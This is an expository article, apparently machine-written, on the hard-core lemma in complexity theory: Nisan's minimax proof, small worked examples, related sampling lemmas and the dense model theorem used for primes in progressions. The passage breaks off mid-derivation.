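# The hard-core lemma by minimax, its links to dense model and regularity theorems, and what bounded overseers can certify

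## Hard functions, bounded testers and the hard-core lemma

The hard-core lemma is a theorem of computational complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires. It concerns yes/no problems that small programs solve on most inputs but never on all. In the mid-1990s Russell Impagliazzo proved that every such problem has one fixed, fairly large collection of inputs on which no somewhat smaller program does much better than a coin toss. Noam Nisan found another proof using John von Neumann's minimax theorem about games. The same idea yields the dense model theorem, a tool from the study of prime numbers, and a general regularity theorem that also covers approximations of large graphs. All of these results describe what a judge with limited resources cannot tell apart, so they bear on how much a person or program can certify about the work of a stronger system.

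### Circuits, testers and hardness

Complexity theorists measure effort with Boolean circuits. A circuit is a fixed network of gates, each of which turns one or two bits into one, and the output of the last gate is the circuit's answer. Its *size* $s$ is the number of gates. (*Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, 2023) counts the wires between gates instead, which changes the size only by a small constant factor.) A circuit takes inputs of one fixed length, $n$ bits, and its designer may build in any data that fit. A good circuit only has to exist, even if no one could find it. A proof that no circuit of size $s$ solves a problem is therefore strong, because it also covers programs that come with well-chosen hints.

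Every function of $n$ bits has a circuit of size about $2^n/n$, as Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues (2024) recall in *The sample complexity of smooth boosting*, so it makes sense to assume hardness only for smaller $s$.

Fix a finite domain $X$, for instance all strings of $n$ bits, and a *target* $g$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each input. A *tester* $f$ is a function that also answers 0 or 1, and a *tester class* $F$ is the set of functions a bounded judge can compute, for example all circuits of size at most $s$. (Fractional answers do no harm: an answer of 0.7 stands for answering 1 with probability 0.7.) The target is *δ-hard* for $F$ if every tester in the class disagrees with it on at least a $\delta$ fraction of the inputs:

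$$\Pr_{x}[f(x)\neq g(x)]\;\ge\;\delta\qquad\text{for every } f\in F,$$

with $x$ uniform on $X$. No target is more than ½-hard once $F$ contains the two constant functions, since "always 1" or "always 0" is right at least half the time. That makes ½ the natural zero point, and a tester's *advantage* is the amount by which its probability of success exceeds ½. Much of the literature writes answers as +1 and −1 and works with correlation, which is twice the advantage.

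### Four inputs and two testers

A very small case shows most of what happens later. The domain has four equally likely inputs, and there are two testers.

| Input | $g$ | $f_1$ | $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tester $f_1$ is wrong only on c, and $f_2$ only on d. Each succeeds with probability ¾, an advantage of ¼. Combining them can't improve on this, even though they never fail together. On both c and d, $f_1$ answers 0 and $f_2$ answers 1, but $g$ is 1 on c and 0 on d. Any rule based on the two answers therefore gives c and d the same verdict and gets one of them wrong. Every function of $f_1$ and $f_2$ thus errs on at least a quarter of the inputs, so $g$ is ¼-hard for all such functions, which is a much stronger property than being ¼-hard for the two testers themselves.

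### Density and indistinguishability

The hard collection in the lemma is in general a probability distribution, with a set of inputs as a special case. A distribution $A$ is *δ-dense* in another distribution if $A$ gives no input more than $1/\delta$ times the probability that the other gives it. The model case is the uniform distribution on a $\delta$ fraction of the domain. Any $A$ that is δ-dense in the uniform distribution is literally a $\delta$ share of it, as the lecture notes *Amplifying Hardness* (2006) explain, because for some distribution $B$

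$$\text{uniform}\;=\;\delta\cdot A+(1-\delta)\cdot B .$$

Sampling from $A$ with probability $\delta$ and from $B$ otherwise gives a uniform input. Density means that $\delta\cdot A(x)$ never exceeds the uniform probability of $x$, so subtracting it from that probability leaves a nonnegative remainder. These remainders sum to $1-\delta$, and dividing them by $1-\delta$ gives $B$. In the four-input example, the uniform distribution on {c, d} is ½-dense, and $B$ is uniform on {a, b}.

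Two distributions are *ε-indistinguishable* to $F$ if every tester in $F$ has averages on them that differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The distribution that always produces c and the one that always produces d have no input in common. But $f_1$ averages 0 on both and $f_2$ averages 1 on both, so the distributions are 0-indistinguishable to these testers.

For functions the definition has the same spirit. A function $h$ with values between 0 and 1 is ε-indistinguishable from $g$ if

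$$\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[f(x)\,(g(x)-h(x))\bigr]\Bigr|\;\le\;\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every } f\in F .$$

A yes/no tester picks out the inputs it answers with 1, and the condition compares the totals of $g$ and $h$ over those inputs. Take $h$ = 1, 0, ½, ½ on a, b, c, d. Tester $f_1$ picks out only a, where $g$ and $h$ agree. Tester $f_2$ picks out a, c and d, where the differences are 0, +½ and −½ and cancel. So $h$ passes both tests perfectly even though it is off by ½ on half the domain. Indistinguishability means only that the testers cannot separate the inputs where $h$ is too high from those where it is too low. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, stress that it does not make $h$ a good approximation of $g$ input by input.

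Extreme hardness is a special case of indistinguishability. If $g$ averages ½ under some distribution, then a line of algebra gives

$$\Pr[f(x)=g(x)]=\tfrac12+2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x)\,(g(x)-\tfrac12)\bigr],$$

so a tester's advantage in predicting $g$ is exactly twice its ability to tell $g$ from the constant ½. Casacuberta and colleagues credit the equivalence to Andrew Yao. It lets a proof move freely between "nobody in $F$ can predict $g$ here" and "to $F$, $g$ looks like a coin toss here".

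### One hard set for all circuits

Suppose every circuit of size $s$ errs on at least 1% of inputs, though different circuits may err on different inputs. It is easy to construct a hard set for any single circuit. Kumar (2025) does this at the start of *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* by taking the inputs on which the circuit is wrong and adding an equal number on which it is right, so that the circuit is right on exactly half of the set. But this construction produces a new set for each circuit, and there are an enormous number of circuits.

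*Amplifying Hardness* compares two ways a function $g$ can be hard. The difficulty may be spread over the whole domain, so that $g$ is roughly $\delta$-hard on every sizeable set of inputs. Or $g$ may be nearly unpredictable on a set of density about $\delta$ and possibly easy everywhere else. Surprisingly, such a set always exists. Trevisan, quoted by Blanc and colleagues, has called this result "one of the bits of magic of complexity theory".

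In the form that the lecture notes give it, the hard-core lemma runs as follows. Let $g$ be δ-hard for circuits of size $s$, and let $\varepsilon$ lie between 0 and 1. Then there is a distribution $A$, δ-dense in the uniform distribution, such that

$$\Pr_{x\sim A}[f(x)=g(x)]\;\le\;\tfrac12+\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every circuit } f \text{ of size at most } s'=\frac{\varepsilon^2 s}{100\,\log\bigl(1/(\delta\varepsilon)\bigr)} .$$

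Such an $A$ is a *hard-core distribution*. The content of the lemma is that a single $A$ works for all circuits of size $s'$.

In the four-input example, the uniform distribution on {c, d} is hard for both testers. Each is right on one of the two inputs ($f_1$ on d, $f_2$ on c) and wrong on the other, so both have advantage exactly zero. A common hard set is thus one where each tester is right about half the time. The testers need not be wrong on the same inputs, and here their error sets, {c} and {d}, do not overlap. A set on which a tester was always wrong would not be hard, because flipping the tester's answers would make it perfect there.

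The circuits in the conclusion are much smaller than those in the hypothesis. With $\delta$ = 1% and $\varepsilon$ = 5%, the formula shrinks $s$ by a factor of a few hundred thousand. Part of that comes from a loose constant, and Kumar gives the smallest known loss as a factor of order $\varepsilon^2/\log(1/\delta)$, with a constant factor also lost in the density. But some gap between hypothesis and conclusion is unavoidable, as a different set of testers shows. Suppose three testers on the same four inputs are wrong only on a, only on b and only on c. Each errs on a quarter of the domain, just as $f_1$ and $f_2$ do. But any one input defeats at most one of the three, so under any distribution their success probabilities average at least ⅔, and at least one tester does that well. No hard-core distribution therefore exists with $\varepsilon$ below ⅙. The conclusion fails because a majority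 vote of the three is always right, so $g$ is not hard for combinations of them. The lemma needs hardness against circuits large enough to contain many small circuits and a vote among them.

On a large domain, one can replace the distribution $A$ with a set, with a small loss in $\varepsilon$. One builds the set by including each input at random, with probability proportional to its weight under $A$. For any one circuit, success on the random set will almost certainly be close to success on $A$, and there are few enough circuits of size $s'$ that some set works for all of them. Thomas Holenstein later improved the density from $\delta$ to the optimal $2\delta$, which is the density of {c, d} in the example.

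### The minimax theorem

The hard-core lemma guarantees a single dense distribution on which every circuit fails. The lemma is hard because of the order of the quantifiers, since it is nearly trivial to show that each circuit fails on some dense distribution of its own. Von Neumann's minimax theorem allows an exchange of this kind in games.

In a finite zero-sum game, two players each have a finite list of moves, and one pays the other $W_{ij}$ when the payer chooses row $i$ of a table $W$ and the receiver chooses column $j$. If the players cannot randomize, the result can depend heavily on who commits first. Suppose the payer chooses input c or d, the receiver chooses tester $f_1$ or $f_2$, and the payment is 1 if the tester is right on the input and 0 otherwise. A payer who has to announce an input first always loses 1, because for either input the receiver can name a tester that gets it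 right. A receiver who has to announce a tester first gets 0, because the payer can then choose an input that the tester gets wrong.

Now let each player commit to probabilities instead, $q_i$ for the rows and $p_j$ for the columns. The theorem is that the order stops mattering:

$$\min_{q}\,\max_{p}\,\sum_{i,j} q_i\,W_{ij}\,p_j\;=\;\max_{p}\,\min_{q}\,\sum_{i,j} q_i\,W_{ij}\,p_j .$$

The payer commits first on the left side, and the receiver commits first on the right. In the small game, both sides equal ½. If the payer flips a fair coin to choose between c and d, either tester's expected payoff is at most ½. If the receiver flips a fair coin to choose between $f_1$ and $f_2$, the expected payoff is ½ on either input.

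Goldreich, Nisan and Wigderson, in *On Yao's XOR-Lemma*, use the minimax theorem in the form that proofs need. If for every mixture of rows the receiver has some column that earns more than a value $v$, then the receiver has a single mixture of columns that earns more than $v$ against every row. The hard-core lemma needs this exchange of quantifiers, with rows standing for inputs or sets of inputs, columns for circuits, and the payment for success in predicting $g$. However, the theorem yields a probability distribution over circuits, which is not yet a small circuit.

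### Where the lemma came from

The lemma first mattered because it gave a new proof of Yao's XOR lemma, a standard way to turn a slightly hard problem into a very hard one. The harder problem is to decide whether $g$ equals 1 on an odd number of $k$ independent inputs. If $g$ is δ-hard for small circuits, the advantage of somewhat smaller circuits on this problem shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows. Goldreich and colleagues point out that, contrary to common belief, Yao's 1982 paper does not contain the result. Yao presented it in talks, and Leonid Levin published the first proof.

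The XOR lemma follows almost directly from the hard-core lemma. By the density identity, each of the $k$ inputs comes from $A$ with probability $\delta$ and from $B$ otherwise. The chance that none comes from $A$ is $(1-\delta)^k$, which is about 0.00004 for $\delta$ = 1% and a thousand inputs. Otherwise, at least one input comes from $A$, where $g$ looks like a coin toss, and one unpredictable bit makes the parity unpredictable. If a circuit could still predict the parity, fixing the other $k-1$ inputs at suitable values and building them into the circuit would give a predictor for $g$ on $A$.

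Impagliazzo found the lemma while studying whether the $k$ inputs need to be fully independent or whether a pseudo-random choice, which uses fewer random bits, would do. It appeared in an informal note of August 1994, with a proof that gradually reweights the inputs. Suppose the lemma fails, so that on every dense distribution some small circuit beats guessing by a fair amount. All inputs start with equal weight, and some circuit does well on that distribution. Each input has a margin, the number of circuits so far that were right on it minus the number that were wrong. An input keeps its full weight while its margin is zero or negative, loses weight steadily as the margin grows, and drops out once the margin is large enough. The new weights define a new distribution, some circuit does well on that one too, and the process repeats. After at most about $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$ rounds, a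 majority vote of the collected circuits is right on more than a $1-\delta$ fraction of the inputs. A circuit of size $s$ can compute this vote, which contradicts the hardness of $g$. Machine learning researchers call this method boosting, which combines many predictors that are barely useful into one that is accurate.

The note does not use a game or the minimax theorem. Impagliazzo's 1995 FOCS paper, *Hard-core Distributions for Somewhat Hard Problems*, is a later version of the note, and later authors trace Nisan's argument to it. Trevisan and colleagues cite the paper when they distinguish Nisan's proof, which uses the minimax theorem, from Impagliazzo's original proof, which they describe as boosting. The exposition *New Proofs of the Green–Tao–Ziegler Dense Model Theorem* (2008) also names Nisan's proof of Impagliazzo's theorem as the inspiration for its own.

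## Nisan's proof by the minimax theorem

Impagliazzo's 1995 paper gives Nisan's proof as an alternative to the reweighting argument (Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala, *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels*, 2026). Nisan reduces the lemma to the question of which player in a game must commit first. In the proof, $g$ is δ-hard for circuits of size $s$, the domain has $N$ inputs, and $s'$ is a smaller circuit size chosen near the end.

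### The game

One player picks a circuit $f$ of size at most $s'$. The other picks a distribution $A$ that is δ-dense in the uniform distribution, and pays the circuit player the advantage of $f$ on $A$:

$$\Pr_{x\sim A}[f(x)=g(x)]-\tfrac12 .$$

A negative payoff is a loss for the circuit player. *Amplifying Hardness*, which calls the circuit player Noam and the distribution player Russell, scores a right answer +1 and a wrong one −1. Its payoffs are therefore twice the ones here, so a payoff of 0.1 in those notes means a success probability of 0.55 and an advantage of 0.05.

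A hard-core distribution is a first move by the distribution player that keeps the payoff at or below $\varepsilon$ no matter which circuit the other player then chooses. Proving the lemma therefore means showing that such a move exists.

The player choosing the distribution has an easy reply when moving second. The circuit $f$ is then known, and it errs on at least $\delta N$ inputs because $s'$ is at most $s$. The uniform distribution on those inputs is δ-dense and $f$ is always wrong on it, so the circuit player loses ½. The same distribution would be a bad first move, because the circuit player could reply with the negation of $f$, which is always right on it.

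### Exchanging the order of play

The minimax theorem applies to finite games with randomized moves, so there are two things to check.

If the distribution player randomizes, the result is still a δ-dense distribution. Choosing at random among several δ-dense distributions and then sampling from the chosen one is the same as sampling from their weighted average. Each distribution gives every input a probability of at most $1/(\delta N)$, so the average does too and is therefore δ-dense. The proof uses distributions instead of sets because a mixture of uniform distributions on two different sets is usually not uniform on any set.

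Finiteness takes slightly more work, since there are infinitely many δ-dense distributions. Nandakumar's *Impagliazzo hardcore predicate lemma* (2023) uses only uniform distributions on sets of exactly $\delta N$ inputs, which is enough because every δ-dense distribution is a mixture of those. On four inputs with $\delta$ = ½, for example, the probabilities ½, ¼, ¼, 0 on a, b, c, d are an equal mixture of the uniform distributions on {a, b} and {a, c}. (If $\delta N$ is not a whole number, Goldreich and colleagues let each basic distribution have one exceptional input with a smaller weight.) The game is now finite but very large, since even with 1,000 inputs and $\delta$ = 0.02 the distribution player has more than $10^{41}$ sets to choose from.

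To prove the lemma, it is enough to show that the distribution player can answer each mixture of circuits with a δ-dense distribution that keeps the expected payment below $\varepsilon$. The minimax theorem then gives a single δ-dense distribution that keeps the expected payment below $\varepsilon$ against every circuit.

This exchange has a short geometric proof. Each mixture of circuits gives a list with one number per set, equal to $\varepsilon$ minus the mixture's expected payoff on that set. The lists form a convex region, because mixing two mixtures of circuits averages their lists. By assumption, every list has at least one positive entry. Adding every list obtained by raising entries of a list in the region gives a larger region that is still convex and still does not contain the all-zero list.

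Let $z$ be its point closest to zero. No entry of $z$ is negative, since raising a negative entry to zero would give a closer point. And every list $y$ in the region has a positive inner product with $z$, since otherwise a short step from $z$ towards $y$ would lead closer to zero. Dividing $z$ by the sum of its entries gives probabilities on the sets, and under these probabilities $\varepsilon$ minus the payment is positive on average for every circuit. (*Amplifying Hardness* skips the enlargement and takes the closest point of the original region. That point can have negative entries, and then it doesn't define probabilities.)

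### Answering a fixed mixture of circuits

We still need to find a good reply to a known mixture. For each input $x$, let $p(x)$ be the probability that a circuit drawn from the mixture is correct on $x$. The mixture may involve a huge number of circuits, so the hardness of $g$ for circuits of size $s$ does not apply to it directly. Nisan's proof therefore replaces the mixture with a small sample of circuits drawn from it.

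Let $m$ be the majority vote of $t$ circuits drawn independently from the mixture. A circuit for $m$ contains the $t$ sampled circuits plus a vote-counter, whose size is proportional to $t$. If $s'$ is a little below $s/t$, then $m$ has size at most $s$, so it errs on a set $E$ of at least $\delta N$ inputs, whichever circuits are drawn. The distribution player replies with the uniform distribution on $E$.

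By construction this defeats $m$, but it also has to work against the mixture. Call an input *clear* if $p(x)$ is at least $\tfrac12+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}$. On a clear input the majority of a large sample is very likely to be right, so the input can end up in $E$ only through an unlucky draw. The Chernoff bound, which limits how far an average of independent trials strays from its expectation, puts the probability of this at no more than $e^{-t\varepsilon^2/2}$. Taking

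$$t=\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon}$$

makes this probability at most $\delta\varepsilon$. The expected number of clear inputs on which the majority fails is then at most $\delta\varepsilon N$, so at least one draw has no more than that many. Fix such a draw. Since $E$ has at least $\delta N$ members, clear inputs make up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it. Even if the mixture is always right on those, its average success on $E$ is at most

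$$\varepsilon\cdot 1+(1-\varepsilon)\Bigl(\tfrac12+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\Bigr)=\tfrac12+\varepsilon-\tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\;<\;\tfrac12+\varepsilon .$$

The reply to the mixture keeps the payoff below $\varepsilon$. Since the mixture was arbitrary, the minimax theorem gives the hard-core distribution, which completes the proof.

The notes *Amplifying Hardness* need two small corrections here. In the hard-core lemma, both $t$ and the size bound contain $\log(\delta\varepsilon)$, which is negative. This should be $\log(1/\delta\varepsilon)$, as in the notes' own XOR lemma and in *Complexity of Hard-Core Set Proofs* (2011). The notes also set the threshold for a clear input at $\varepsilon$ on their scale, but the averaging step needs $\varepsilon/2$. This second correction changes only the constants.

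### How many circuits the vote needs

If $\delta = 0.02$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, then $1/(\delta\varepsilon)$ is 1,000 and $\ln(1/\delta\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ is about 2,800. The factor of 2 in the formula above raises this to about 5,500, while moving the threshold for clear inputs up to $\tfrac12+0.9\varepsilon$ lowers it to about 2,100. Either way, the circuits in the conclusion are a few thousand times smaller than those in the hypothesis. The constant of 100 in the usual statement would make them a few hundred thousand times smaller. Blanc et al. and Kumar showed that a loss of order $\varepsilon^2$ is unavoidable in general.

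The number of inputs does not appear in $t$, but it does appear in the version that Nandakumar takes from Arora and Barak's textbook, which argues by contradiction. If the lemma fails, the minimax theorem gives a mixture of circuits whose success probability is at least $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ on every $\delta$-dense distribution. Call an input tough if the mixture's success probability on it is below $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$, and easy otherwise. There are fewer than $\delta N$ tough inputs, since otherwise the uniform distribution on them would be $\delta$-dense and the mixture's success probability on it would be too low. A vote of $50n/\varepsilon^2$ sampled circuits is wrong on any given easy input with probability below $2^{-n}$, so some sample's vote is right on all the easy inputs. That vote errs on less than a $\delta$ fraction of the domain, which contradicts the hardness of $g$. This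 proof is easier to remember, but for 100-bit inputs and $\varepsilon = 0.05$ it uses a vote of two million circuits.

Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, turned the sampling step into a lemma about all zero-sum games, which Althöfer found independently. Suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that the opponent has $c$ possible moves. Then a player can get within $\varepsilon$ of the best guaranteed result by choosing uniformly from a list of only $k$ moves, possibly with repetitions, where

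$$k\;\ge\;\frac{\ln c}{2\varepsilon^2} .$$

To prove this, we draw the list at random from an optimal strategy. Against any one move of the opponent, the list's average result is worse than the optimum by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}$. For $k$ just above the bound, this probability is less than $1/c$. The expected number of the opponent's $c$ moves against which the list falls short by $\varepsilon$ or more is then below one, so some list has no such moves against it.

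The circuit player's opponent has $2^n$ moves, one for each input. With $n = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the lemma gives a list of about 14,000 circuits. Nisan's proof needs fewer because its vote is allowed to be wrong on a small fraction of the inputs.

Lipton and Young also applied their lemma to the other player, without any density requirement. Suppose that no circuit smaller than $s_0$ computes $g$ on every input, where size is the number of bits needed to describe the circuit. Then for any $s$ up to $\varepsilon^2 s_0/(3n)$ and large enough $n$, there is a list of $s/\varepsilon^2$ inputs such that every circuit of size $s$ errs on at least a $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ fraction of them. With $\varepsilon = \tfrac13$, every such circuit errs on at least a sixth of a list of $9s$ inputs. They call the list an anti-checker, and it is short enough that a circuit about $n$ times larger could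 memorize it. Worst-case hardness therefore gives a hard collection of inputs, but perhaps a tiny one. The collection in the hard-core lemma is large because that lemma assumes every circuit errs on a $\delta$ fraction of inputs.

### Two small games solved

In the four-input example, $\delta$ is ¼, so the density condition allows any distribution. Both testers are always right on a and b, so the solution is the same as for c and d alone. The distribution player does best with the uniform distribution on {c, d}, and the circuit player does best with an even mixture of the two testers. The value of the game is a success probability of ½, which is an advantage of zero.

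The distribution player does worse when the required density exceeds ½. At density ¾, no input may have probability above ⅓. The player's best choice is to put ⅓ on each of c and d and split the remaining ⅓ between a and b, and each tester then succeeds with probability ⅔. At density 1, only the uniform distribution is allowed, and each tester succeeds with probability ¾. The highest density at which a perfect hard core exists is therefore ½, which is $2\delta$.

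This ceiling is general, for a reason given in the informal note where Impagliazzo first stated the lemma, which Skyum (1994) published in *Complexity Theory*. If $g$ is a coin toss on a set of density $2\delta$ and easy everywhere else, a circuit can be right with probability $(1-2\delta)+\tfrac12\cdot 2\delta=1-\delta$. This is exactly the hardness assumed in the hypothesis, so the hypothesis can't imply a larger hard core.

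Now take the three testers that are never wrong together, on just the three inputs where one of them fails.

| Input | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | wrong | right | right | right |
| b | right | wrong | right | right |
| c | right | right | wrong | right |

The uniform distribution limits each of the three testers to a success probability of ⅔. No distribution can set a lower limit, so ⅔ is the value of the game and there is no hard core with $\varepsilon$ below ⅙. Nisan's proof fails at the step where the distribution player replies to a fixed mixture of testers. If the circuit player mixes the three testers equally, the majority vote of a large sample is almost certainly correct on all three inputs. The error set $E$ is then empty, so the distribution player has no inputs on which to place a distribution.

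### From a distribution to a set

We randomly round a hard-core distribution $A$ to a set $H$ by including each input $x$ independently with probability $\delta N\cdot A(x)$, which is at most 1 by the density condition on $A$. The expected size of $H$ is $\delta N$, and for any circuit $f$, the expected number of inputs in $H$ on which $f$ is right is $\delta N$ times the success probability of $f$ on $A$.

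Both numbers are sums of independent choices, so on a large domain they stay very close to their expectations. Take $n$ = 40, $\delta$ = 0.02 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.05, so that $H$ has about 22 billion members. If a circuit has an advantage of at most $\varepsilon$ on $A$, the chance that its advantage on $H$ exceeds $2\varepsilon$ is below $e^{-6{,}000{,}000}$. In a circuit with 100,000 gates, each gate has 16 possible types and two sources among the inputs and the other gates, so there are at most about $2^{3{,}700{,}000}$ such circuits, or roughly $e^{2{,}600{,}000}$. The sum of their failure chances is still negligible, so almost every choice of $H$ is hard for all of them at once.

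Goldreich and colleagues carried out the same rounding for inputs that are not uniformly distributed. The rounding would fail if a few inputs had most of the probability, since the size of $H$ would then depend on a few coin tosses. But such inputs can't contribute to the hardness of $g$, because a designer can build their answers into the circuit. In the 1994 note, Impagliazzo called the conversion "just a technicality" and expected the weighted version to be enough for all applications.

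### The missing factor of two

The version of Nisan's proof above gives a hard core of density $\delta$, half the maximum possible. Holenstein raised the density to $2\delta$, but according to Kumar this reduces the circuit size to order $\varepsilon^2 s/n$, instead of $\varepsilon^2 s/\log(1/\delta)$.

Gopalan and colleagues explain where the factor of two comes from. Write all answers as +1 and −1, and give each input a weight $\mu(x)$ between 0 and 1, so that the average weight is the density. They look for the largest density such that $\mathbb{E}[\mu(x)f(x)g(x)]$ lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ for every tester $f$. (Here $\varepsilon$ limits the total correlation, without dividing by the density.) They prove that this largest density equals

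$$\min_{\lambda}\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max\bigl(0,\;1-g(x)\,c_\lambda(x)\bigr)\Bigr]+\varepsilon\sum_i|\lambda_i|,\qquad c_\lambda=\sum_i\lambda_i f_i .$$

The expression in square brackets is the *hinge loss*, a standard penalty in machine learning. It is 0 if the weighted vote $c_\lambda$ agrees with $g$ by a margin of at least 1, is 1 if the vote is tied, and grows linearly as the vote moves further toward the wrong answer.

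The density can't exceed this minimum because, for any weights $\mu$ and any $\lambda$, the average hinge loss is at least $\mathbb{E}[\mu(1-g\,c_\lambda)]$, which is at least the density minus $\varepsilon\sum|\lambda_i|$. Equality is harder to prove. It follows from Fenchel's duality theorem, which pairs minimization problems with maximization problems and implies the minimax theorem for two-player games.

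The factor of two comes from turning a vote into an answer. We clip the vote to a value $c_\lambda(x)$ between −1 and +1, which never increases the hinge loss, and then answer +1 with probability $(1+c_\lambda(x))/2$ and −1 otherwise. The chance of error is $(1-g(x)c_\lambda(x))/2$, which is half the hinge loss of the clipped vote. So if every such vote errs on at least a $\delta$ fraction of inputs, every hinge loss is at least $2\delta$, and a hard core of density $2\delta$ exists. In the four-input example with $\varepsilon$ = 0, the average of $f_1$ and $f_2$ agrees with $g$ by a margin of 1 on a and b and is tied on c and d. Its mean hinge loss is ½, the same as the density of {c, d}.

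### One distribution for every advantage

In Nisan's game, $\varepsilon$ determines how large the circuits may be, so the distribution player's best choice depends on $\varepsilon$. A distribution that limits large circuits to an advantage of 0.1 does not necessarily limit much smaller circuits to 0.001. Ben-David and Blais (2020) removed this dependence in *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms* by changing the payoff while keeping the outline of the argument.

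Their circuits output a probability for each answer. A circuit that gives probability $p$ to the correct answer scores $1-\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 0 for a forecast of ½, 1 for a certain and correct forecast, and very negative for a confident mistake. The distribution player tries to maximize the ratio of a circuit's size to its expected score. An ordinary circuit with a small advantage $\gamma$ needs a vote of about $1/\gamma^2$ copies to become reliable. The matching forecast scores about $2\gamma^2$, so the number of forecasts needed is proportional to 1 divided by the score. The ratio therefore makes small circuits with low scores comparable to large circuits with high scores.

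Von Neumann's theorem doesn't cover ratios, so Ben-David and Blais extended a more general minimax theorem by Maurice Sion. If some forecasting circuit has a low ratio on every δ-dense distribution, then it scores badly on fewer than $\delta N$ inputs, and combining copies of it gives a circuit of size at most $s$ that contradicts the hardness of $g$. Otherwise, a single δ-dense distribution makes the ratio high for every forecasting circuit. On that distribution, for every $r$, all circuits of size $r$ have an advantage of at most $4\sqrt{r/s_1}$, where $s_1$ is of order $s/\log(1/\delta)$.

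### A proof of existence

Nisan's argument uses very little that is specific to circuits. Impagliazzo's note observes that the lemma holds for any starting distribution and for any non-uniform model of computation (one that allows a separate program for each input length) closed under taking majorities. Gopalan and colleagues state the lemma for an arbitrary class of testers. Either some average of $O(\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2)$ members of the class, cut off at a suitable threshold, agrees with $g$ on at least a $1-\delta$ fraction of inputs, or there is a hard-core weighting of density $2\delta$. The three-tester game falls under the first case.

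The two main steps also work for resources other than size. *Solving One of Many Instances Is Almost as Hard as Solving One* (2026) applies them to formula depth, the length of the longest chain of gates. The minimax theorem first gives a distribution over formulas such that, at each of $M$ points, a formula drawn from it is right with probability at least $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$. A majority construction by Leslie Valiant then turns this distribution into one formula that is right at all $M$ points, adding only $O(\log(1/\varepsilon)+\log\log M)$ to the depth.

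However, the proof does not show how to find a hard core. The minimax theorem guarantees an optimal mixture over a list of sets, but the list is far too long to write down. The rounding argument shows that most random choices work, but it does not identify one that does. The proof also does not help with recognizing a hard core, since checking a proposed set directly would require trying every circuit of size $s'$. Finally, it does not bound the computation needed to decide whether a given input belongs to the set.

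Lipton and Young's short lists are somewhat easier to find. For the standard hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, they showed that one can compute a hard distribution of inputs in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. A question at that level is whether some short object passes a quick test against every short challenge. Here the object is a list of inputs and the challenges are circuits. A δ-dense distribution can't be such a list, because it must cover at least a $\delta$ fraction of the domain.

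Nandakumar points out that Impagliazzo's original proof, unlike Nisan's, is constructive because it computes the weights round by round. *A Uniform Min-Max Theorem* applies an algorithm of that kind to the game, and so obtains results about ordinary algorithms, whereas Nisan's proof covers only circuits.

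## The dense model theorem proved by the same exchange

Nisan's exchange of quantifiers also proves the dense model theorem, which comes from number theory. For some sets that are too sparse to study directly, the theorem supplies a substitute, a large set or spread-out distribution that no tester in a given class can distinguish from the sparse one. Ben Green and Terence Tao proved the first such theorem to show that the primes contain arithmetic progressions of every length. *Dense Subsets of Pseudorandom Sets* (Reingold, Trevisan and colleagues, 2008) gave a shorter proof modelled on Nisan's, and Timothy Gowers independently found nearly the same proof.

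### From dense sets to the primes

An arithmetic progression is a list of numbers with equal gaps, such as the ten primes 199, 409, 619, …, 2089, which are 210 apart. Szemerédi's theorem, from 1975, guarantees a progression of $k$ terms in any set that contains a fixed positive fraction of the integers up to $N$, once $N$ is large enough. The theorem doesn't apply to the primes, because the fraction of numbers up to $N$ that are prime tends to zero as $N$ grows. Only about 1 in 230 of the numbers up to $10^{100}$ is prime. A much sharper version of the theorem would cover the primes by density alone. One now exists for progressions of three terms, but the known bounds for four or more are still far too weak, according to *On the Green-Tao theorem for sparse sets* (Teräväinen and Wang, 2026).

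Green and Tao's *The primes contain arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions* instead places the primes inside a larger sparse set $R$ that behaves like a random set. $R$ consists of "almost primes", roughly the numbers with few prime factors, and the primes make up a constant fraction of it. (Strictly, $R$ is a weighting of the integers, taken from work by Goldston and Yıldırım on gaps between primes.) Half of all integers are even but only one prime is, and every other small divisor biases the primes in the same way, so no random-looking set can contain the primes as a constant fraction. Green and Tao therefore keep only the numbers that leave remainder 1 when divided by $W$, the product of all primes below a slowly growing limit.

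The dense model theorem now gives a set $M$ that contains a constant fraction of the integers and that the testers cannot distinguish from the primes. A stronger form of Szemerédi's theorem, due to Varnavides, guarantees that $M$ contains at least a constant fraction $c$ of all progressions of length $k$, where $c$ depends only on $k$ and the density of $M$. It remains to show that the primes contain a comparable share, since $M$ and the primes may have no numbers in common.

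For this last step, give each prime a weight $d(x)$ and every other number the weight 0, scaled so that $d$ averages a constant $\delta$. Since primes are rare, the weights on them are large. The model is a function $m$ with values between 0 and 1 and the same average. The weighted share of progressions among the primes is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,u}\bigl[d(x)\,d(x+u)\cdots d(x+(k-1)u)\bigr].$$

We replace $d$ by $m$ in one factor at a time. Replacing it in the factor $d(x)$ changes the total by

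$$\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[(d(x)-m(x))\,f(x)\bigr],\qquad f(x)=\mathbb{E}_u\bigl[d(x+u)\cdots d(x+(k-1)u)\bigr].$$

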